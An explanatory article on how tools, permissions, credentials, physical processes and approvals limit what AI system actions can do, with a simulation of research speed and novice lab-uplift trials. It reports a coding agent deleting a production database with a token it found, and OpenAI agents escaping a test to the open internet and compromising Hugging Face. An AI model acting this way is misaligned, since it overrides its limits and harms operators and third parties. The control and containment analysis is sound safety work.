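# Physical and operational limits on the real-world effects of AI system actions

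## From an AI output to a change in the world

An AI model computes an output from an input. The output of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is text, which may be an answer, computer code, or a command that other software can run. The text alone changes nothing outside the computer that produced it. Whether it affects a bank balance, a patient or a machine depends on conditions mostly outside the model, including the software connected to it, the credentials and materials it can use, the people who read its output, and the time that physical processes take. These conditions are the physical and operational limits on an AI system's effects.

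When AI models only chatted, nearly all their effects on the world depended on a person acting on their output, and the physical and operational limits on those effects drew little attention. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe how developers now build models into agents, which are programs that run a model in a loop, carry out the commands it emits and feed the results back in. An agent's output can query a database, edit a company's code or move a laboratory instrument. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) explains that a mistake that once only misinformed somebody can now sell off a portfolio or erase a file system.

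### Six links

In a hypothetical case, a biotechnology firm tests batches of protein samples, and a model reviewing the results correctly concludes that batch 12 is contaminated. It outputs "Discard batch 12."

Those words need a channel to carry them, such as a screen that a scientist reads or a software connection to a database or a robot. Someone or something with the authority to act has to accept them. The batch itself, a working machine or a person free to do the work, and somewhere to put the waste all have to be available. A process has to run, such as a deletion on a disk or an arm carrying a plate across a bench. The outcome follows, and the firm may or may not be able to reverse it. Including the output itself, there are six links, and any of them can stop or slow the effect.

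The output fails whenever the model gets the answer wrong, and one successful demonstration is a poor guide to how often that happens. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its errors are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. Zhu and Cai make this point in discussing τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in simulated retail and airline settings. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes ten tasks in a row only about 35% of the time.

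The channel may run in only one direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the example of read-only access to a database, where the agent can see the records of batch 12 but cannot delete them. Authority is harder to pin down because a system's technical access can exceed its authorisation, as the paper notes. In that case, a written rule limits the system only where a control enforces it.

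Slow processes also help by giving people time to step in, though that time is of little use if nobody has the means to. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of the 1,213 kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system, more than the legal power.

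For a single route from output to effect, the chance of the effect is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded: that the output is right, that the channel carries it, that somebody or something accepts it, and so on down the chain. Suppose a model writes the right command to delete a database 90% of the time but has no connection to the database. Raising its accuracy to 99% would leave the chance of deletion at zero, because the command still couldn't reach the database. Giving the same model a connection and a credential that the database accepts automatically would raise the chance of deletion from zero to about 90%.

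The simple product cannot describe a whole deployment, which has many routes at once, including some that nobody has listed. Sienicki and Sienicki write a system's effective power as a function of its cognitive capability, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination, relative to the surrounding institutions. They choose not to specify the function's form, which seems right because nobody has measured it.

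### The terms

Ordinary language doesn't distinguish between several of these links, so "the AI can delete the database" might mean any of three things. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research separate them in a framework of deployment context, affordances and permissions. In their example, a system may have a working connection to a social media site and read posts there, but lack permission to publish. It may also have permission to publish but no connection, which makes the permission useless.

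| Term | Meaning | In the case of batch 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do with suitable tools, instructions and access | Spotting the contamination |
| Real-world effect | A change outside the computation itself, in data, money, machines, materials or people's actions | The records or the samples are gone |
| Affordance | A tool, connection or resource through which a system could affect its surroundings | A link to the database or the robot arm |
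| Permission | An authorisation to use an affordance in a given way | Leave to delete records as well as read them |
| Deployment context | The use of a system, together with the environment in which it runs | Checking test results in a working laboratory |
| Custody | Actual possession of something an action needs, such as a material, a credential, funds or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Holding the database key, or the samples |
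| Containment | Technical boundaries that limit what a running system can reach, whatever it tries to do | A network with no path from the agent's computer to the live database |
| Blast radius | The most damage a system could do with the access it has | One batch, or every record the firm owns |

### The same instruction in three settings

In a chat window, a model can only display the text "Discard batch 12" on a scientist's screen. The effect depends on the scientist, who holds the authority to act and has to read the advice, believe it, and walk to the freezer. If she is away, nothing happens until she returns. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a paper on security testing, similarly says that a chatbot's bad answer may be harmless in isolation, while the same model inside a clinical or access-control workflow can change what an institution does.

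An AI model running as a coding agent with production credentials has access to the live systems that a firm's customers depend on. It can send commands to those systems, the records are already on disk, and deleting them is nearly instant. Whether the agent can delete them therefore depends almost entirely on what its credentials allow.

In April 2026, a valid access token was enough for a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to delete the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took 9 seconds and the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem, and nobody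 had told it to delete anything. It found a Railway access token in a file on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command. Railway's interface checked that the token was valid and ran the command, as it would have for any deployment script.

This token had the broadest access Railway offers, covering everything in the account across every workspace, so the possible damage extended far beyond the task. The OECD's entry, which carries an AI-generated summary, reports significant data loss, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Railway has an interest in saying so, but it also held the offsite backups, which makes it the more reliable source on this point.

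That agent was wrong and the model in the invented case is right, but a correct deletion with a valid token would have passed through the same links at the same speed. No link between the token and the disk checked whether the deletion was a good idea.

The third setting is the laboratory. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common software layer through which AI agents can operate microscopes, robot arms and liquid handlers (machines that pipette) (Forlini, 2026). According to Anthropic, each device gets a driver that accepts simple "read" commands, such as getting a temperature, and "write" commands, such as setting one. A reference file for the agent lists what the device can measure, what can be adjusted, and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

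"Discard batch 12" now becomes a series of write commands that move an arm, close a gripper and release a plate over a bin. The limiting links here are resources and process. If the batch is in a freezer without a programming interface, the standard can't be used to retrieve it. Having the right credentials also won't fix a gripper that slips. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech, who used the system to automate a routine protein measurement, had a mild physical failure when samples foamed. They had to guide Claude to recognise that the problem needed a physical correction and was not a software bug.

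Physical limits constrain an agent much less when a laboratory's equipment already has sensors and a software interface. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, had an agent develop a controller for its lasers, and the controller recovers the lasers' precise frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a type of dilution experiment about three times faster than before. Anthropic reported both results, and both came from equipment prepared in this way.

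### Nature, arrangements and possession

These limits differ in what it takes to remove them.

Some limits come from nature. Copying DNA for a standard test takes repeated cycles of heating and cooling, whether a student or a model gave the command. A faster model shortens the pauses between steps, but it cannot supply missing materials or energy.

Other limits are arrangements that people can change overnight, in either direction. Before the PocketOS incident, a customer who deleted a storage volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the programming interface was immediate and final. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a product notice of 1 May, announced the 48-hour delay for both. The delay did not make the model involved any less likely to make a mistake, but by slowing the last step it let customers reverse a mistake that had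 previously been an emergency. Safeguards can be removed just as easily, for example when a manager who finds approvals tiresome switches them off.

Possession is also distinct from permission, as the April deletion shows. No one had given the agent permission to use that token for that job, but the token was in a file it could read, and the interface checked only whether the agent had the token. Physical custody is more secure in one respect, because somebody will notice that stolen samples are missing, whereas copying a credential leaves the original in place.

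### People as a channel

Without tools, an agent cannot use a database or a robot arm, but a scientist who reads its output can still carry out its instructions herself. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a text-only system has influence when people rely on its recommendations. Its output then affects the world through what those people do.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* rates human confirmation as a stronger barrier when the reviewer has independent evidence, knows where the information came from, and has the time and standing to object. A scientist who checks the raw measurements tests the model's claim, but if she sees only the model's summary of them, she does little more than pass the claim on.

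Agents can also hire people. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace whose software interface lets an agent search for workers, post a paid task, inspect the evidence of completion and release the money. They cite a February 2026 study of 303 tasks on the site, which traced 99 of them, about a third, to the channels that software uses. The study also found tasks involving credential fraud, impersonation and attempts to get around authentication. It covers only one site at one point in time, and a person may still be behind a task posted through a software channel. Still, an agent can pay people to do physical work it cannot do itself, provided it has a budget and a connection to the marketplace. A model with no tools can affect the world only through the people who read its output.

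### Whether intelligence finds access

Some researchers hold that an AI system's access matters more than its intelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) therefore proposes pursuing safety by restricting what AI systems control and know. Others hold that a sufficiently intelligent system will gain access anyway, by persuading people to grant it or by getting around the barriers itself.

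The disagreement is over whether a better model raises only the first factor in the product of links or the later ones too. In a passage from their work on AI as a "normal technology", quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split intelligence into capability and power, and expect people and organisations to keep most of the control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the opposing fear, that a superintelligence beyond human control would take energy and computing infrastructure for its own goals. Stix and colleagues hold a position between these two. They recommend limits on access for now, but think it plausible that much more advanced systems will persuade or compel people to loosen them.

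A token with a narrower scope would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which gives the access side some support. But nobody gave the agent that token. The agent found it, which took no great intelligence. An incident from July 2026 is harder to blame on a credential left carelessly in a file. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were being tested for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, when they found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not intended and broke out to the open internet. Seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face's own defences detected and stopped the intrusion, so a limit eventually held at the target rather than at the source.

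Proponents of restricting control acknowledge two exceptions to their argument. In purely digital work, experiments run at the speed of computation, and manipulating people can bypass physical constraints. The first exception covers the coding agent and the second can cover the chat window, so the argument from physical limits is strongest in the laboratory.

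## Experiments, construction and the time they take

A laboratory project is part thinking and part waiting. Researchers read, plan and analyse, but they also grow cells, order reagents and leave instruments running overnight. If an AI system speeds up only the thinking, the project as a whole speeds up by less. Let s be the share of the project's time that goes on reasoning, and let k be the factor by which AI speeds that reasoning up. Then:

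total gain = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The denominator is the project's new length as a fraction of its old length. The waiting still takes 1 − s, while the reasoning shrinks from s to s/k. If a project lasts 50 weeks and 10 of them are reasoning, s is 0.2. Reasoning ten times faster shortens the project to 41 weeks, a speedup of 1.22 times. Even instant reasoning would shorten it only to 40 weeks, a speedup of 1.25 times, unless the waiting is also shortened.

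Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to people who work with AI agents. It counts only mental effort and treats physical steps as an additional delay. In Liang's example, an agent designs the perfect drug in seconds, but the clinical trials still take years. Biology accounts for only part of that delay. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, much of the work of speeding up drug development concerns policy and operations more than scientific ability, and people could choose to shorten those delays.

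Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions with the company's models, gives a rough idea of s in real research. A Chinese news account, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), reports the main estimates. If fully used, AI could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours on a new project, with a median of 38%. If those hours fell to zero, the formula would give a gain of 1.6 times at the median and 2.1 times at 52%. The study's own estimates for statistics and computer science, 2.02 and 1.96 times, are close to the upper figure.

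A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), adds that output in the same two fields would rise 15 to 16 times if AI did every non-physical step. In the formula, a 16-fold gain means about 6% of the work remains. These figures are scenarios, not forecasts. Anthropic was studying its own product, and a language model produced most of the key measures.

The formula's bigger weakness is that it assumes the project's steps are fixed. Better reasoning can change which experiments a scientist runs. A scientist who chooses well might need three experiments where a colleague needs thirty, which shortens the total wait even though each experiment takes as long as before. Estimating how much time this could save requires a model of how scientists choose experiments.

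### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer offers such a model in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, the paper behind the proposal to restrict what AI systems control and know. It starts from a formula for a system's competence, meaning its ability to have an effect:

competence = IKC + KC + C

Each letter is a score between 0 and 1 for a particular field and time span. I is intelligence. K is task-relevant knowledge that the system can act on. C is control, which combines affordances and permissions, so it covers the actions that the system is both able and allowed to carry out.

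The term IKC covers effects that depend on discovering something new. KC covers effects that come from following a known procedure, which takes know-how but little brilliance. That know-how includes hands-on skill, and laboratory trials with novices test how much of this skill AI can supply. C alone covers effects that need little more than raw access, such as an agent's deletion of the PocketOS database.

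Two historical arguments motivate the formula. Archimedes was probably as clever as Einstein, but he couldn't have produced the theory of relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the experimental results that prompted it. Rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have done enormous harm with little understanding of economics or public health.

These examples make it plausible that intelligence does nothing without knowledge and control, but they don't establish how large each term should be. With K = 1 and C = 0.5, going from zero intelligence to the maximum, superintelligence, raises competence from 1.0 to 1.5, the largest proportional rise for any values of K and C. Nobody has measured such a rise. It follows from adding three terms with equal weight, and Luuk describes the sum as an accounting device, not a calibrated law. The sum can illustrate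 the view that control matters more than intelligence, but it can't be evidence for that view.

One testable definition of intelligence is skill at choosing which hypotheses to test. Two systems with the same knowledge and computing budget each produce a ranked list of hypotheses, and researchers run the experiments. The more intelligent system is the one whose list scores better on average, with confirmed hypotheses near the top counting at least as much as those further down.

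Let b be that skill, from 0 to 1, and let r be the share of the available hypotheses that are productive. With probability b the system picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore:

p = b + (1 − b)r

In a field where one hypothesis in ten is productive, a strong system with b = 0.9 has a 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 chance of success per test. A weak system with b = 0.1 has a chance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the strong system is about 4.8 times as likely to succeed. If each test takes a week, a success takes 1.1 weeks on average with the strong system and 5.3 weeks with the weak one.

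The advantage depends on how hard the search is. If every hypothesis is productive, both systems always succeed and the ratio is 1. As productive hypotheses become rarer, random picks help both systems less, and the ratio rises towards an upper limit of 9 (0.9/0.1).

Luuk argues against the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which an AI system goes from superhuman intelligence to decisive power within days or weeks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in terms of minutes, hours or days, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote of self-improvement reaching superintelligence in weeks or less. Luuk lists conditions that would together be enough for a fast catastrophe: a superintelligent system exists, it has the knowledge it needs or gets it quickly, it quickly turns that knowledge into control, the knowledge and control are enough to cause the harm, and it misuses them at once.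 Luuk argues that if the knowledge has to come from slow physical experiments, the system can't get it quickly enough for a fast catastrophe.

### The simulation

To quantify this, Luuk simulated agents searching for improvements among 100 hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a switch that may raise or lower a score, depending on the settings of several others. The agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. In five of the six scenarios, Luuk also mixed in useless hypotheses, up to nine for every real one. Every test adds to the total time, whether or not it succeeds, and the run ends when the agent has made every improvement available to it.

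Two scenarios include authorisation gates, points where an action must wait for independent approval. Luuk placed ten of them at the hypotheses that the most other hypotheses depend on. A gated test takes 20 times as long as normal in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. Luuk ran each scenario 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence. The table gives the mean times for three of those levels.

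| Scenario | Cost of a normal test | Weak agent (b = 0.1) | Strong agent (b = 0.9) | Perfect selector (b = 1) | Strong agent's advantage over weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% already known, no useless hypotheses added | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times |
| 70% already known, three useless for each real one | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, 10% known | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
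| Digital with gates | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, 10% known | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical with gates | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

Even a perfect selector needs 902 units of time in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one, a ratio of about 96. This gap mostly reflects an assumption in the simulation, because Luuk set a physical test to take 100 times as long as a digital one and the selector needed roughly nine tests in both settings. The minimum time is real if experiments have a fixed duration, but the simulation can't establish whether they do.

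The ceiling of nine has a similar problem, since it depends entirely on how one scores the weaker agent. With b = 0.009 the ceiling is 100, and with b = 0.0009 it is 1,000. Luuk also ran those cases, and in the physical setting without gates the strong agent was 55 and 82 times faster, respectively. Nobody knows whether a good pharmaceutical research team should score 0.1 or 0.009, and without that number the formula puts no useful limit on how far an AI system could outpace human researchers.

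The results in the first two rows of the table are more robust. Adding useless hypotheses raises the strong agent's advantage from 1.8 times to 7.5 times, even though the strong agent slows slightly, from 12 units to 13, because the weak agent wastes much more time. A large advantage over people therefore doesn't guarantee fast progress. Anyone who predicts both has to describe a search that is hard for people but consists of quick tests.

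In the digital setting, gates reduce the strong agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8, and Luuk concludes that they slow the most intelligent agents disproportionately. This is true relative to each agent's original time, since the strong agent takes nearly five times as long with gates and the weak agent 1.6 times as long. But the gates add more time for the weak agent, about 56 units compared with 41 for the strong agent. The strong agent with gates still finishes well ahead of the weak agent without them.

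Every agent in the simulation waits for approval because it has no other option, whereas the OpenAI agents that reached the open internet in July 2026 had one. The simulation provides no evidence about how well approvals work in practice.

### Ways around the wait

An agent can most easily avoid these delays by working in software, where it can probe a program for flaws or try out a trading strategy without waiting for cells to grow. Luuk accepts this and replies that it makes control more important. Where nature doesn't slow the agent, people can do so by requiring approvals that need a physical key or a second person. Luuk calls this putting "physics in the loop". The approvals work only if they are in place beforehand, and Luuk concedes that they can't stop an agent that gets past them before anyone reacts, as might happen with financial transfers at machine speed.

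Automated laboratories can shorten the tests themselves. Luuk counters that a new method is itself a hypothesis, which somebody must develop, calibrate and compare with known results at the old speed. That applies to a method's first use but not to its thousandth, and Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out. The threefold speed-up of the Carnegie Mellon dilution experiments is a small example. If every test in the simulation sped up that much, the perfect selector's 902 units would fall to about 300.

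Most experiments are still far from being automated. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the Stanford data scientist James Zou says automation is currently limited to "mostly some chemistry experiments" and expects work with animals to be much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

A richer project could instead run many tests at once. Luuk replies that a hundred laboratories can test a hundred candidates in the time one laboratory takes to test one, but steps that each depend on the last must still happen in order. Large-scale testing also takes money, premises and permissions, which are forms of control.

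Parallel testing can make up for poor judgement, but it requires more tests. If the weak agent, which has a 19% chance of success per test, runs 20 independent tests in parallel, the selection formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.81^20, or about 98.5%, that at least one succeeds. This is slightly better than the strong agent's 91% chance on a single test. However, when each of nine steps depends on the result of the one before, both agents need at least the time of nine consecutive tests.

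The hardest objection to assess is that a good enough reasoner may not need new experiments, because the answers are already implicit in existing data. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from little or no evidence. The objection has some force even for systems well short of superintelligence. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can check old results against new hypotheses on a scale no single researcher could match, and so improve the next experiment.

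Luuk answers with the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. Reasoning produced the idea, but it became knowledge when an experiment confirmed it. This is a good answer about science but a weaker one about effects on the world, because an agent can act on a well-founded but unconfirmed guess, and if the guess is right the effect still happens. Acting without the experiment is less reliable, which matters a lot for a plan with many steps and less for a plan with one. Luuk can reply that if existing knowledge is enough, the obstacle becomes gaining the control to use it, as in the table's first row, where intelligence gives the smallest advantage.

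### What scientists report

If physical tests limit progress, faster reasoning should create a backlog of untested ideas. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by surveying 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. That is equivalent to eliminating about 17% of the work in a 40-hour week (s ≈ 0.17), which would make them about 1.2 times as fast overall.

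Untested ideas seem to be accumulating. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Codreanu also told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time verifying its output.

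This is what the partial speed-up formula would predict, but it's far from proof. The figures are self-reported, and the scientists came from online panels, which may have over-represented frequent users of AI. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, asked Codreanu about the quality of the waiting hypotheses, which the study had not examined. If those hypotheses were poor, the backlog wouldn't mean that laboratory work was holding back discovery. Gamble also reports that most of the scientists named a constraint other than physical experiments or data collection. Nearly a quarter named one of those two, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

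Usage records support the same conclusion and don't depend on anyone's memory. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but only about 12% of the sessions with Claude, and researchers hardly use the model for physical tasks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Using AI for these tasks saves time, but writing was rarely the main thing holding up a project.

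### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no physical experiments, so nearly all of the work can speed up (s is close to 1) and the total gain is close to k, the speedup in reasoning. But a small remainder still matters. If s = 0.99 and reasoning is 100 times faster, the total gain is about 50-fold, because the 1% that didn't speed up now makes up about half of the total time.

AI has made very fast progress in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists results that include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many written in a form that a computer can check. There is a smaller example in theoretical physics. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), the former physicist von Hippel recounts challenging AI companies to complete a calculation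 that had seemed out of reach because it required so much computation. Claude completed it within about a month of the challenge.

Hall reports that experimental biology and drug discovery have seen nothing like this acceleration. Researchers can check a proof against formal rules, but they have to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system.

The contrast between mathematics and biology supports the claim that slow tests delay results, but it isn't a clean test of Luuk's argument, for two reasons. First, quick, automatic checking also makes models better at mathematics, because developers can train them on problems with answers that a computer can mark. Anthropic's study treats this suitability for training as one of the factors that separate the tasks AI does well from the rest. Biology may therefore lag partly because the models are worse at it, and that part of the gap could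 close without any change in the laboratory. Second, drug trials take years, so a drug that wouldn't exist without the models of 2026 couldn't have reached patients yet, and the comparison can't show how large the eventual gain in biology will be.

### AI research, power and data centres

Experiments in AI research are digital, but many are large training runs that occupy expensive machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists this experimental computing as a possible bottleneck. If better ideas are worth little without machines to test them on, smarter AI researchers will end up waiting for machines.

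The length of a development cycle also limits how fast AI can improve. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how one improvement in AI leads to further improvements in the next generation of systems. If a new generation takes six months and each gain yields twice as much further gain, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research, the extra progress can at most double every six months, however much research effort goes in. Faster growth requires a shorter cycle or a larger gain per cycle.

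AI computing depends on chip factories, power supplies and buildings. Genewein and colleagues split the growth in effective computing power into three factors. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three. The combined growth is about 11 times a year, which they round down to ten.

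A shortage of electricity or a delay in building data centres mainly affects the middle figure, growth in spending. Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually constrain it. But if spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply to about 4.5 a year. Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious estimate, that the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

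## What laboratory trials show about hands-on skill

A well-chosen experiment still needs someone with the skill to carry it out. A beginner can read that a sample must stay sterile, but she mostly learns to handle the bottle, lid and pipette cleanly by trying it and making mistakes. Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that written instructions don't convey.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, lists several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some is expert judgement that people could write down but rarely do. Some is physical skill, such as a steady hand, and some is spread across a team whose members each know part of a procedure. Language models learn mostly from text, so they should be better at supplying judgement than physical skill.

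Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier hands-on skill is. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from mentors at the bench and that reading is no substitute. Jia and colleagues reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already made some knowledge less tacit. Online video, for example, can show a movement that is hard to describe in a manual.

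Laboratory trials can test whether AI further lowers the barrier posed by the need for hands-on skill. They compare people who have access to an AI system with a control group that doesn't, to measure uplift, which is how much that access improves people's performance.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the largest published trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

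All participants first took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet only. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. They also arranged for the models to run without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so these filters can't explain any failure of the AI to help.

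Together, the five tasks used low-risk materials to model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers collected the samples under code names, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing, so the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI, although the participants did.

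Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The table combines their results with the rounded figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
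| Core: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core: assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) | 16% | 18% |
| Core: getting cells to produce a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Extension: measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

### What so few completions can establish

The percentages in the bottom row represent four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have led by 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates (with AI to without) runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

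The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters also expected a clear benefit. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it could have missed either. The result counts against a very large effect but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

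The individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at them. In cell culture, the AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher. If AI made no difference, a lead at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the other group, and this difference is statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable, though, because excluding people who stopped attending removes some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

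After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this sort 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The best guess is a modest benefit, but no benefit is still possible, and a benefit above 2.6 times is unlikely for these models and users.

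The researchers also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and checked how far each person got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the final step of molecular cloning. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at every step before it, so a group that merely starts more tasks will tend to lead at later steps too. An analysis that accounts for this by using how far each person progressed estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

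AI probably helped novices get started and make more progress. Whether that matters depends on how much time they have. A novice who is three steps from the end after eight weeks has produced nothing, but is more likely to finish in a ninth or tenth week than one who never worked out which materials to order.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Poor advice from the models, as well as the novices' lack of hands-on skill, may explain some of the failures. Molecular cloning, the only task at which the AI group did worse, suggests this. Before touching any equipment, participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, a problem that can be solved entirely on a computer.

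Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 who requested any materials, only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, whereas the original count would have implied a success rate of 12 out of 56 (21%).

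The 41% may overstate the novices' manual skill, because people who arrived at a workable plan were probably more careful than the rest and would have done better at the bench anyway. But just over half of those who requested materials failed at a stage where manual skill could not have helped, and in the transcripts, the models frequently gave wrong advice.

The cell culture results support the same conclusion. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI, which is good evidence for Jia and colleagues' claim that novices can pick up basic technique in weeks. Tacit knowledge still seems to matter. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching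 somebody do the work conveyed things that a text conversation didn't.

While preparing a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025) let volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The team switched to ChatGPT o1, a text-based reasoning model, which seemed to fix the problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

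The pilot had ten participants, all employees with no laboratory experience. All ten could use the internet, and five also had o1. They had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, and could try twice. On the first attempt, three of the five o1 users completed the work, compared with one of the five others. After the second attempt, four o1 users and three of the others had completed it. A chemical test then confirmed the protein in samples from three o1 users and two of the others.

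Comparing groups of five can't establish much about whether AI helps. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed on the first attempt anyway, random assignment would still put three or more of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues sensibly conclude that studies like theirs are most useful for recording where people go wrong.

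### Why the benefit is larger on a computer

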